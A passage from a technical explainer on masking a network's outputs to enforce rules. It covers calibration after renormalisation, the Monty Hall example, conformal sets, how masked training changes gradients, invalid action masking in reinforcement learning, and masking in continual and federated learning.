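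The ratios between the allowed classes can still be meaningful when the allowed mass is small. If the network gave leopard 0.0098 and the other two 0.0001 each, the masked model would report leopard at 0.98. That might be fully justified, because the network may have learned from thousands of leopard pictures that a rosette pattern excludes servals and caracals, and be unsure only about jaguars. Masking produces the same confidence when the ratios are noise, so telling the two cases apart requires checking the masked answers on labelled pictures with a low allowed mass.

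### When the list itself carries information

The network judges the pixels, whereas the program that works out C(x) uses the camera's location. If the network's probabilities are right for pictures from all over the world, Bayes' rule gives the correct way to add the list of allowed species:

P(y | picture, list) ∝ p(y | picture) · P(list | y, picture)

The last factor is the probability that a picture like this would come with this list if it shows cat y. Masking sets the factor to zero for forbidden labels and treats it as equal for all allowed ones. If it differs among the allowed labels, masking gives the wrong probabilities.

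Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. An observer learns only a "coarsened" version of the truth, a set of answers that contains it. The condition holds if the observer was equally likely to receive that set whichever answer in it is true. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, show that the condition rarely holds, and the Monty Hall puzzle is one of their examples.

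A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks door 1. Monty Hall, the host, knows where the car is and always opens a door that hides a goat and that the player did not pick. This time he opens door 3. We can treat the player as a classifier with three labels and no evidence, so each door has a base probability of 1/3. The rule "not door 3" is certainly true, and a mask that enforces it gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. But Monty had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, whereas if it is behind door 1 he could have opened door 2 or door 3, and we assume he chooses between them at random.

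| Car behind | Base probability | Chance that Monty opens door 3 | Product | Correct answer | Masked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So a calibrated base model and a rule that is never wrong can produce a miscalibrated masked model. If the program breaks the tie by tossing a coin, ECE does not detect the problem, because the program assigns its answer a probability of 1/2 and is right half the time. Masking lowers log loss from 1.10 to 0.69 nats, which is most of the available gain, since the correct probabilities would achieve 0.64. The remaining 0.06 nats is due to the miscalibration.

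The even split is wrong because Monty knows where the car is. If he had opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, 1/2 and 1/2 would be correct. A classifier's masked probabilities can be wrong for the same reason whenever someone who knows the answer chooses which classes to mask. For example, an expert using a labelling tool might look at each photograph and cross out one wrong species, but never the one that the network ranked first. The remaining alternatives to that top-ranked species are then more likely than the masked probabilities suggest.

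Location lists can fail the condition by accident. Grünwald and Halpern prove that conditioning on the set is guaranteed to be right, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible sets do not overlap. Suppose all the cameras are in Kenya or Brazil. One list has the three African cats and the other has only jaguar, so the lists do not overlap and the masked probabilities are correct on average over the Kenyan pictures. Now add cameras in Sri Lanka, where the leopard is the only one of the four cats, and suppose they supply half of the world's leopard pictures. Only half of leopard pictures then come with the Kenyan list, while all serval and caracal pictures still do. Halving leopard's weight for the Kenyan picture gives 0.50, 0.37 and 0.13, whereas the mask gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Weighting each species by how common it is at the location corrects this error if the frequencies are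 known.

Overlapping sets are harmless if chance alone decides which one the observer gets. For example, a genetic test of hair samples might separate leopards and jaguars from servals and caracals but sometimes return no result. Masking with its result is correct if the test fails equally often for all four cats. If it fails more often for leopards, "no result" is evidence of a leopard, but a mask that allows all four cats doesn't account for it.

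Often nobody knows how the list of allowed outputs was produced. In the Monty Hall puzzle, if the host's habits are unknown, the correct probability for door 1 lies anywhere between 0 and 1/2, and masking gives 1/2, the top of that range. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for such cases, where plain conditioning gives the wrong answer.

For some rules, the network's input already determines which outputs are allowed. A chess program's network, for example, receives the full position, so a list of legal moves adds no information. If the network were perfectly calibrated, it would give illegal moves no probability and the mask would do nothing. Any probability a real network gives them is an error, and no theorem shows that this error is spread evenly over the legal moves.

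### Language models with a fixed list of answers

All of this is arithmetic, but few published experiments measure calibration on the same predictions before and after a hard mask. The closest experiments use language models as classifiers. For instance, a program asks the model which emotion a comment expresses and masks every token (a word or piece of a word) except the permitted labels.

Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, blame this mask for overconfidence and call the effect renormalisation bias. They tested two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, on Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels and on online comments whose toxicity human raters disagreed about. As an alternative to the mask, they took the model's 50 most probable tokens and credited each to the labels it resembled in meaning. For Qwen-3, the results were:

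| Data | Method | ECE | Brier score | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Mask | 0.574 | 0.842 | 0.229 |
| Emotions | Pooled synonyms | 0.069 | 0.591 | 0.267 |
| Toxicity | Mask | 0.482 | 0.571 | 0.412 |
| Toxicity | Pooled synonyms | 0.108 | 0.517 | 0.451 |

The masked model was badly overconfident, but the experiment compares masking with pooling, not with the unmasked model. Pooling also smooths the probabilities, which would lower the ECE of almost any overconfident classifier. The low macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every label equally, suggests that Qwen-3 was poor at recognising emotions with or without a mask.

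Their diagnosis does identify a real difference from the wildlife camera, where the jaguar mask removes only false answers. A label mask also removes true answers expressed in other words. Suppose a model gives "joy" a probability of 0.03, "sadness" 0.01 and "gloomy" 0.10. Masking everything except the two labels raises joy to 0.75, but if "gloomy" counted towards sadness, joy would have only 0.21. The mask conditions on the model's choice of word as if it were a fact about the comment, which is safe only if the probability on synonyms is divided among the labels in the same proportions as the probability on the labels themselves.

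In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) tested eleven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks with between 3 and 151 labels. They compared the label probabilities from constrained output with the confidence that models state in words and with the agreement among repeated samples. The choice of method rarely made a significant difference to accuracy. Models were best calibrated when they rated their own confidence on a five-step verbal scale, but those ratings were much worse than label probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The label probabilities gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in about 74 to 77 percent of pairs, against 57 to 66 percent for ratings and repeated samples. Label probabilities may therefore be more useful to a researcher deciding which answers to check by hand, even though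 they are less well calibrated.

Restricting a model's answers does not necessarily ruin its calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that the largest models it tested had well-calibrated probabilities over the lettered options of multiple-choice questions. In this format, the model reads the options before it answers, so it probably puts most of its probability on the permitted letters, leaving little for a mask to redistribute.

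Masking leaves the odds between the remaining options unchanged, but showing the model a shorter list can change them, even though both methods produce probabilities over the same labels. This effect can be measured in decision models, which return a probability for each option on a user-supplied list without writing any text. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made 299,463 calls to one such model, TypeSafe AI's Jev. Adding a single option typically shifted the log-odds between the right answer and its main rival by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, and lengthening the list to 255 options shifted them by about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in the odds. Even adding an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most a thousandth of the probability, had an effect. Adding one option barely changed ECE, so the shifts largely averaged out.

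Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, ran the comparison in the other direction by deleting an option. From lists with several correct options, Munot removed the correct option that the model ranked highest, then compared the next correct option's renormalised probability with the probability the model gave when asked again. In a task where the model had to choose passages that help to answer a question, Jev's average was 0.80 by renormalisation and 0.67 on asking again. With legal cases, Jev's averages were 0.72 and 0.71. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions on a third task, renormalisation gave the lower figure, 0.40 against 0.49, so masking doesn't always give the higher probability. Without the true frequencies, we can't tell from these differences which method is better calibrated.

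A model's ranking of the options carries over to a shorter list better than its probabilities do. *JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) studied decision models that score each option separately, and predicted their accuracy on a shorter list by masking their earlier answers. The overall error was 1.33 percentage points for predictions based on the top-ranked remaining option and 21.0 for those based on the probability of the correct label. The second figure is not a calibration error, because even a calibrated model would show a gap. If it always gave two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be right 60 percent of the time but give the correct label an average probability of 0.52.

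Their most striking gain also depends on how the options were selected, as in the Monty Hall problem. On a test with 150 kinds of user request, accuracy rose from 69.0 to 95.4 percent when masking limited the model to lists of five labels. Each list contained the correct label and four to which the model gave low probability. Making such a list requires knowing the answer, so a user with new, unlabelled requests can't expect the same result. Lists of 15 that added random wrong labels to the correct one do satisfy coarsening at random, and they gave about 86 percent accuracy.

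### Recalibrating after the mask

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for overconfidence. It divides all the logits by a positive temperature T before the softmax, using the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled pictures held back from training (*Probability Bounding*, 2025). A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Minus infinity divided by T is still minus infinity, so forbidden labels keep a probability of zero. At T = 2, the Kenyan picture's masked probabilities change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and the labels keep the same ranking.

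The temperature T should be chosen to minimize the loss of the masked model. Dividing the logits by T before or after adding the mask gives the same result. A temperature fitted to the base model partly corrects its confusion of leopards with jaguars, which the mask has already removed, and may be quite wrong for telling leopards from servals. Held-out pictures whose true label is forbidden have infinite log loss at every temperature, so the fit should exclude them, and their share can be reported as an estimate of the rule's error rate.

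A single temperature can't repair all miscalibration, because it applies the same correction to a picture with an allowed mass of 0.99, which the mask barely changed, as to one with 0.01. With enough labelled pictures, one can fit separate temperatures for high and low allowed mass. No temperature can fix the Monty Hall classifier, because its two equal logits stay equal after scaling.

### The allowed mass as a warning

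Renormalisation discards the allowed mass, but the program can save it and report it next to the answer. An ecologist who reads "leopard, 0.60, allowed mass 0.01" can see that the network strongly favoured a forbidden species before masking, and could not see this from "leopard, 0.60" alone. The animal may be a leopard that looks like a jaguar, the picture may be bad, or the animal may be the escaped jaguar, which would make the rule wrong. A person should look at the picture in each case, so the program should abstain when the allowed mass is tiny. To set the cutoff, one sorts labelled pictures by allowed mass and finds the level below which the masked answers are wrong too often.

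Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, gives an example of how renormalisation can hide uncertainty. Porcedda asked Jev true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities were known, and found that a simple formula could largely explain the distortion in its two-option answers. The formula assumes that Jev has a hidden third share for "uncertain", drops it, and divides the other two by their sum. Suppose the shares are 0.400 for true, 0.367 for uncertain and 0.233 for false. The reported probability of true is then 0.400/0.633, or 0.632. If a wrong decision costs 100 and passing the case to a person costs 45, a program that uses the 0.632 will act on "true", at an expected cost of 36.8. But if the uncertain share might belong to either side, the expected cost could be as high as 60 for acting on "true" and 76.7 for acting on "false", so the program should pass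 the case on.

Undoing the supposed renormalisation raised the average overlap between Jev's probabilities and the true ones from 0.764 to 0.880, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the correction is useful, but weaker evidence for the hidden share, because Porcedda inferred that share from other answers and fitted the formula to the same questions.

Alam, Uddin and Pasha (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, build a related warning into a system that predicts properties of materials and molecules. The system moves each prediction to the nearest value that obeys the physical constraints, and increases the stated uncertainty with the square of the distance moved. They report an ECE 34.7 percent lower than comparable networks without constraints. But they also trained the system directly to reduce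 its calibration error, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the constraints.

The allowed mass only detects conflicts between the network and the rule. A classifier for four cat species, shown a tapir, may well put all its probability on leopard, with an allowed mass near 1. Munot tested lists with no correct option, and the average confidence of the top choice still ranged from 0.49 to 0.87. When the wrong options came from unrelated examples, models given a "none of the above" option chose it for at least 93 percent of the lists. On the legal cases, where the wrong options were the original ones for each case, they chose it for only 7 to 37 percent.

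### Sets of answers that obey the rule

Conformal prediction does not need calibrated probabilities. It returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, say 90 percent. The basic version takes 99 labelled pictures that the network was not trained on and scores each one as one minus the probability the network gave its true label. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new picture, the set contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its true label is in the set with a probability of at least 90 percent. This holds for any network, however badly calibrated, but only on average over pictures, so the probability for a particular species can be lower.

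The rule can then shrink the set. If the threshold is 0.95, the base model's set for the Kenyan picture is jaguar, leopard and serval, and removing jaguar, which the rule forbids, leaves leopard and serval. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, call this semantic filtering and point out that it preserves the guarantee if every true label obeys the rule.

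It is easy to extend the result to a fallible rule. Let α be the permitted miss rate, here 0.10, and r the rule error rate. The shortened set misses the true label only if the original set missed it, which happens with a probability of at most α, or if the rule forbids it, which happens with probability r. The chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

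P(true label in the shortened set) ≥ 1 − α − r

A rule that is wrong in 2 percent of cases therefore lowers the guarantee from 90 to 88 percent at worst. The loss is smaller if the original set already missed some of the exceptions. This argument does not require a calibrated network or coarsening at random. The shortened set is sometimes empty because the original contained only jaguar. An empty set is a warning, much like a tiny probability mass on the allowed labels. With a perfect rule, at most a share α of pictures produce an empty set, since each empty set means that the original set missed the true label.

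Computing the scores from the masked probabilities avoids the loss of coverage. Ledaguenel and colleagues also describe this variant. A picture whose true label is forbidden then has the largest possible score, 1, and such pictures count when the threshold is set. The guarantee stays at 90 percent, but the sets are somewhat larger. If the rule is wrong more often than the permitted miss rate, the threshold will usually rise to 1 and the set will contain every label, including forbidden ones, because no set that obeys the rule could reach the guaranteed coverage.

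## What does masking do to gradients and to what the network learns?

An engineer can apply the mask only after training, or during training as well by computing the loss from the masked probabilities. Masking during training changes the gradient, which has an entry for each logit showing how fast the loss rises as that logit rises. Each training step moves the logits roughly against the gradient, so a positive entry lowers its logit and a negative entry raises it.

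### The gradient of the masked loss

If the true label t is allowed, the masked cross-entropy loss for one picture is

L_C = −z(t) + ln Σₖ exp(z(k)), with the sum over allowed labels only

To find the gradient, differentiate with respect to each logit z(y). The first term contributes −1 if y is the true label and 0 otherwise. For an allowed label, the logarithm contributes exp(z(y)) divided by the sum, which is the masked probability. A forbidden logit appears nowhere in the formula, so its derivative is exactly zero:

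∂L_C/∂z(y) = p_C(y) − 1[y = t] for allowed y, and 0 for forbidden y

Here 1[y = t] is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. The ordinary loss has the gradient p(y) − 1[y = t] for every label. The two losses differ by −ln Z, where Z is the allowed mass, so the ordinary gradient is the masked gradient plus the gradient of −ln Z. For the Kenyan picture, if the animal is a leopard:

| | Leopard | Serval | Caracal | Jaguar |
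|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.763 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.644 |
| Masked gradient | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Gradient of −ln Z | −0.428 | −0.158 | −0.058 | 0.644 |

On this picture, ordinary training mostly lowers the jaguar logit. Masked training only separates the leopard from the other African cats, and it pushes the serval and caracal logits down 2.81 times as hard. The gradient in the last row lowers the jaguar logit and raises those of the three allowed cats in proportion to their current probabilities. This part of the gradient teaches the rule, and masking removes exactly this part. Penalty training can restore it, since −ln Z is one way to measure how badly the network breaks the rule.

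### What the network fails to learn

When the mask excludes jaguar from a Kenyan picture, the loss is the same whether jaguar's logit is 3 or 300. If every Kenyan picture is masked during training, the loss on those pictures never pushes the network to lower jaguar's logit, and the trained network may label every leopard a jaguar once someone turns the mask off.

The forbidden logit still changes. A network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers extract from the picture. Training on the Kenyan picture does not change jaguar's own weights, but it does change the earlier layers, which all labels share. This changes the features and therefore jaguar's logit, and no part of the loss corrects the logit if it drifts upwards.

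Masked training can also prevent the network from learning anything from a picture. Suppose the engineer adds pictures from Brazil, where the mask allows only jaguar. The masked probability of jaguar is then 1 before any training, so the loss and gradient are both zero. A network trained on both countries with both masks would never learn what a jaguar looks like, however many jaguar pictures it saw.

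A training label that the rule forbids causes the opposite problem. If the escaped zoo jaguar appears in the Kenyan training set with its correct label, the average training loss is infinite, just as the log loss is at test time. Some programs replace forbidden logits with a large negative constant, such as −100 million, which gives this picture a loss of about 100 million. Its gradient is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090, 0), where the last entry is zero because the constant doesn't depend on jaguar's logit. The update lowers leopard's logit more than the other two, so the network becomes less sure of leopards and learns nothing about jaguars. It is better to find such pictures before training and either correct their labels or leave them out.

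A soft mask keeps some of the signal. With a penalty of μ = 5, jaguar's entry in the gradient is 0.012, compared with 0.644 without a mask.

### Why a masked agent can still learn

Most of the evidence on masked training comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes a state, such as the position in a game, and its network assigns a probability to each action, which is called the agent's policy. The agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities and may receive a reward. The total reward over a game is its return. Policy gradient methods raise the probability of actions that preceded high returns.

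Programs that played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 used masks to exclude invalid actions, but their developers described the technique in only a few sentences. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gave the first detailed analysis. Its first example has four actions whose logits are all 1. If the agent draws the first action and receives a reward of 1, the update without masking is proportional to (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The signs are reversed from the leopard example because the agent is maximising reward instead of minimising loss. If the third action is invalid and the program masks it, the update becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

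Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is still a correct policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network and changes which actions the agent takes. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's weights, as the standard policy gradient theorem requires.

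The theorem applies to the masked policy, so the update improves the behaviour of the network and mask together, but it isn't guaranteed to improve the network's behaviour without the mask.

### The harvesting experiment

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game. The agent received a reward of 1 each time it harvested resources and each time it delivered them to its base, in games of at most 200 steps. Each command has eight parts, including which unit should act, what it should do and in which direction. The agent selects a unit by choosing a square on the map, but usually only two squares hold a unit it can command. A randomly chosen square is therefore valid with a probability of 0.125 on a 4 by 4 map and about 0.003 on a 24 by 24 map.

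They compared masking with a penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each invalid command. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They also took the agents trained with a mask and tested them without it. The average returns over four runs were:

| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
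| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The penalised agents mostly learned the rule. On the larger maps, agents with a penalty of 0.1 selected almost no invalid units, but they rarely harvested anything. A large penalty also made agents explore less, and agents with a penalty of 1 failed even on the smallest map. Masked agents found their first reward within the first 0.1 percent of training on every map, whereas penalised agents on the 10 by 10 map needed between 1.6 and 3.4 percent.

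Removing the mask reduced the return by 16 to 57 percent. On the 16 by 16 map, the agents then chose an invalid unit about 165 times per game, wasting most of their 200 steps. This is expected, because the zero gradient meant that training never gave them a reason to avoid those choices. They still collected some resources, because the logits of the valid actions remained useful whenever the agents sampled one. The test was mild, since the mask covered only two of the eight parts of a command, and the agents had to learn the rules for the other six in the ordinary way.

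Masking also helps in the full game. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents to fight an opponent on a 16 by 16 map, where a single unit has about 50 million possible commands, most of them invalid. They call masking one of two essential techniques. Their best agent, trained for about 60 hours on one machine, beat every program they tried from past μRTS competitions.

When a mask wrongly forbids a good action, the agent can't learn that the action is good, because it never tries it and the masked logit gets zero gradient. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) used masks to impose rules of thumb on problems such as scheduling a car factory's paint shop. For an inventory problem, such a rule might forbid producing more than twice the previous period's demand.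 Some of the masks helped a great deal. In managing peak electricity load, where the agent could switch equipment off only a limited number of times, agents without a mask never learned an effective policy. But Stappert and colleagues also found that overly restrictive masks could produce worse policies.

### Masking the draw but not the gradient

A programmer may draw actions from the masked probabilities but forget to use those probabilities in the update. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. The agent still never takes an invalid action, but the logits of invalid actions now receive a gradient. In the example with four actions, the update is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which lowers the logit of the invalid third action, although the agent could not have drawn it.

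This does not teach the network the rule, because the invalid action's logit moves according to how well the valid actions turned out. If the first action had led to a reward of −1, every sign would flip and the update would raise the invalid action's logit by 0.25.

In the harvesting game, naive masking scored 59.6, 40.0, 40.0 and 38.5 on the four maps, from smallest to largest. On the smallest map, it outperformed correct masking because the agent learned to cross the map and harvest more resources there. On the largest, it took 49 percent of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18 percent for correct masking. Naive masking also produced a far higher KL divergence between the policies before and after an update than any other method. Huang and Ontañón warn that such abrupt changes could hurt performance on harder tasks, although the returns in this experiment show little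 evidence of harm.

A more direct way to teach the rule is to add a penalty to the loss. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) propose this for an agent that schedules jobs on factory machines. The penalty is the total probability of the invalid actions, multiplied by a constant. The program must compute it from the unmasked probabilities, because masking sets the probabilities of invalid actions to zero and leaves them with no gradient. They expect the agent to rely less on the external mask over time, but their ablation experiment only compares masking with no masking, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained with this penalty can manage without a mask. They use the penalty for the factory's permanent rules and an ordinary mask for machine breakdowns, because breakdowns are outside events that the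 agent gains nothing by learning to predict.

### Actions that are invalid now and needed later

The harvesting experiment shows that unmasked agents can fail, largely because valid commands are rare. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause. Suppose an agent starts in a long corridor with a staircase at the end. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. Because all states share the same network weights, the probability also falls at the staircase. By the time the agent gets there, it has almost stopped trying to descend.

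To make this precise, Zabounidis and colleagues assume that the logit of action a in state s is φ(s)·w(a), where φ(s) is the list of features for the state and w(a) is the list of weights for the action. They also assume that all n actions start with equal probability. Let s* be a state that the agent has not visited, in which a is valid. After T training steps, the probability of a in that state satisfies

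π(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n

where K is the sum of the reductions κ that the individual steps make in the logit of a at s*. Each reduction is

κ = η · φ(s*) · E[ π(a | s) · |A(s, a)| · φ(s) ]

Here η is the learning rate and E is the average over the states that the agent visits. A(s, a) is the advantage, the difference between the expected return after action a and the policy's average return from the same state. The bound holds under two conditions:

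- In every visited state, a is invalid and worse than the best valid action by some positive margin. This makes its advantage negative, so training lowers its logit.
- The features of s* point partly in the same direction as the weighted average of the visited states' features, so that κ is positive. If they were perpendicular, updates in the corridor would not affect the staircase.

The proof uses the fact that advantages average to zero under the policy, so the changes to the n logits in any state add up to zero. If all logits start at 0, their average therefore stays at 0. The average of their exponentials is at least the exponential of their average, which is 1, so the softmax denominator can't fall below n. The numerator for a has shrunk to exp(−K), which gives the bound.

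With 43 actions, the starting probability is 0.023, and a total logit reduction of about 5.4 lowers it below 0.0001. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but the formula shows only that it is exponential in K. Each reduction κ contains the action's current probability in the visited states, so the reductions shrink as the action becomes rare. If the probability falls at the same rate everywhere and the advantages keep their size, K grows logarithmically with T, and the bound falls roughly as 1/T.

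A common remedy for neglected actions is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many actions. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that such a bonus keeps π(a | s*) above exp(−R/(β(1 − γ))) in the long run, where R is the largest reward, β is the size of the bonus, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which they used for two of their three network designs, and R = 1, this lower bound is exp(−10,000), far too weak a guarantee to be useful.

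### How much the suppression costs

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the theory in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which between five and eight are valid in a typical state. An agent can descend only when it stands on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending in states where this was possible fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and remained below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With the mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The probability of opening a door in MiniHack, a dungeon game with 11 actions, followed the same pattern, falling from 0.09 to below 0.001 without a mask.

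Unmasked agents eventually recovered. After a billion frames of Craftax, the best of three network designs had a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with it. The second design had 36.7 without and 38.3 with, and the third had 26.9 without and 30.4 with. In a simpler version of the game, the best design did slightly better without the mask (19.2) than with it (18.9). So the suppression looks mainly like a delay, which matters most when training time is short or when the agent needs the suppressed action to get any reward at all.

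The second condition of the theorem depends on how similar the features are in states where an action is valid and states where it isn't. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this similarity as a correlation in the network's last hidden layer. In masked agents, it stayed at about 0.8 or higher. These agents never had to tell the two kinds of state apart, because the mask did it. In unmasked agents, the correlation for the action "descend" fell to about 0.3.

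In this experiment, the masked network also gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid, before the mask removed it. Training had raised the action's logit on ladders, where it is useful. Because the features on and off the ladder were so similar, the logit rose in both places, and nothing pushed it down where the action was invalid.

### Training the network to predict the mask

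Zabounidis and colleagues' solution keeps the mask and adds a second task. For each action, an extra output predicts whether the action is valid in the current state, and the program trains these outputs on the true mask. Their gradient flows into the layers they share with the policy, which pushes the network to represent the difference between a ladder and a bare floor. After training, the program can build a mask from the predictions, allowing each action whose predicted chance of being valid is above one half.

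When a predicted mask wrongly forbids an action, the error is harmless if the agent would never take that action, but it may end the game if the action is the only useful one. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore weight each prediction by how much an error would change the policy, measured by KL divergence. A hard mask would make some of these divergences infinite, so for this calculation they use a soft mask that sets forbidden logits to −20.

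With the weighted task, the correlation between features for valid and invalid states fell to about 0.4. In a separate run that followed "descend" through early training, it fell only to between 0.65 and 0.7, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The returns in Craftax for the best network design were:

| Training | Tested with the true mask | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 43.9 |
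| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask, with unweighted prediction task | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask, with weighted prediction task | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Losing the true mask lowered the return of the agent with the weighted prediction task from 48.8 to 43.2, or by 11 percent. (In a separate series of runs with five different weights on the prediction task, the loss was within 5 percent for the three largest weights and greater for the other two.) Zabounidis and colleagues put the loss at 2 percent, but they compare the 43.2 this agent reached with a predicted mask to the 43.9 of a different agent that never had a mask. Someone who will not have the true mask after training therefore gains little in final performance from this method. It does spare the agent the long suppression phase, and it lets people inspect and correct the agent's predictions about which actions are valid.

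The predictions were 99 percent accurate. If that is the accuracy for each action in each state, a mask with 43 entries contains an error in roughly two states out of five. The predicted mask approximates the rule well, but it can't guarantee that the agent obeys it.

The Craftax agent trained only with the mask collapsed completely without it, whereas the harvesting agents kept at least 43 percent of their return. One possible reason is that the Craftax mask covered the whole action, while the harvesting mask left six of the action's eight parts for the agent to learn. Another is that a Craftax agent that wastes its turns can starve or be killed. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test either explanation.

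### Classifiers with absent classes

If suppression comes from shared weights, it should also affect ordinary classifiers, and it does whenever a class is missing from the current training data but will matter later. This happens in continual learning, where classes arrive one group after another. Suppose a network has learned leopards and servals, and then receives a batch that contains only caracals and jaguars. Every picture in the batch has a target of zero for leopard and serval. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), an analysis of how features change in continual learning, derives the gradient for each old logit, which equals that class's current probability. Every new picture therefore pushes the old logits down.

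Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, prevented this with a mask. Their network trains on each new batch together with a few stored pictures of earlier classes. For the new pictures, they restrict the softmax to the classes in the batch, which sets the gradient for the absent classes to zero. They use the full softmax for the stored pictures. At test time there is no mask, so the network chooses among all the classes it has seen.

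On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was trained on two classes at a time. With the smallest store of old pictures, the mask raised final accuracy from 19.7 to 35.6 percent. The gain was smaller when the network also trained on randomly altered copies of the pictures (data augmentation). Accuracy then rose from 28.4 to 35.1 percent with the smallest store, and from 49.4 to 53.7 percent with the largest. With the mask, the features of old classes also shifted much less when a new group arrived, which supports the shared-weights explanation.

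Masking has also been tested in federated learning, where many devices, called clients, each train a copy of the network on their own data and a server averages the results. A phone whose owner photographs only dogs will train its copy to lower the logits of every other class. Legate, Caccia and Belilovsky (2023), in *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning*, multiply each class's term in the softmax denominator by its share of the client's data. This has the same gradient as adding the logarithm of the share to the logit. A class that makes up 1 percent of the data therefore gets a soft mask that subtracts 4.6 from its logit, and an absent class gets a hard mask.

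In one experiment with 30 clients, this raised accuracy from 80.0 to 86.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4 to 64.0 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With 100 clients and the best learning rate for each method, the gains were smaller, from 83.6 to 85.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 50.0 to 58.1 percent on CIFAR-100. Accuracy did not improve on a set of handwritten characters. The advantage was greatest when the clients' data differed most and disappeared when all clients had similar data, as one would expect if the benefit comes from protecting absent classes.

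Unlike the masked Craftax agent, these classifiers work without a mask at test time, probably because each class is masked in some batches and present in others, so the network still learns to distinguish it from the other classes. Caccia and colleagues' results for an earlier method, SS-IL, support this. SS-IL masks the stored pictures as well, so old and new classes never compete in the same softmax. With the smallest store and no augmentation, it reached 29.6 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 35.6 percent for the method that masks only the new pictures. SS-IL did especially poorly on the newest classes because it had not learned to tell them from the old ones. With 20 groups of classes instead of five, the newest group counted for less in the average, and on one set of pictures SS-IL did about as well as the other method.

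Several methods therefore weaken the mask instead of applying it everywhere. *MAP* (2024), a method for federated learning, multiplies the push on missing classes by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves their weights fixed and 1 gives the ordinary softmax. *Continual Learning by Three-Phase Consolidation* (2024) describes a mask that blocks the downward push on a class with few examples in the batch as long as its score is well below that of the true class. If the score comes close enough to risk a wrong answer, the mask lets the gradient through. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) describes a hard mask for the classes absent from each batch, and drops it at test time because the mask is built from the true labels, which aren't available for new pictures.

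## Should the rule be applied in training, at prediction, or both?

An engineer who knows the rule can ignore it, penalise violations during training, mask only at prediction, or mask during both training and prediction. If the true label is allowed, the training losses for these four designs differ only in the weight they give to −ln Z, where Z is the total probability the model assigns to allowed outputs before masking.

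| Design | Training loss for one picture | Prediction | Forbidden answer possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | cross-entropy | softmax | Yes |
| Penalty training | cross-entropy + ρ · (−ln Z) | softmax | Yes |
| Mask at prediction only | cross-entropy | masked softmax | No |
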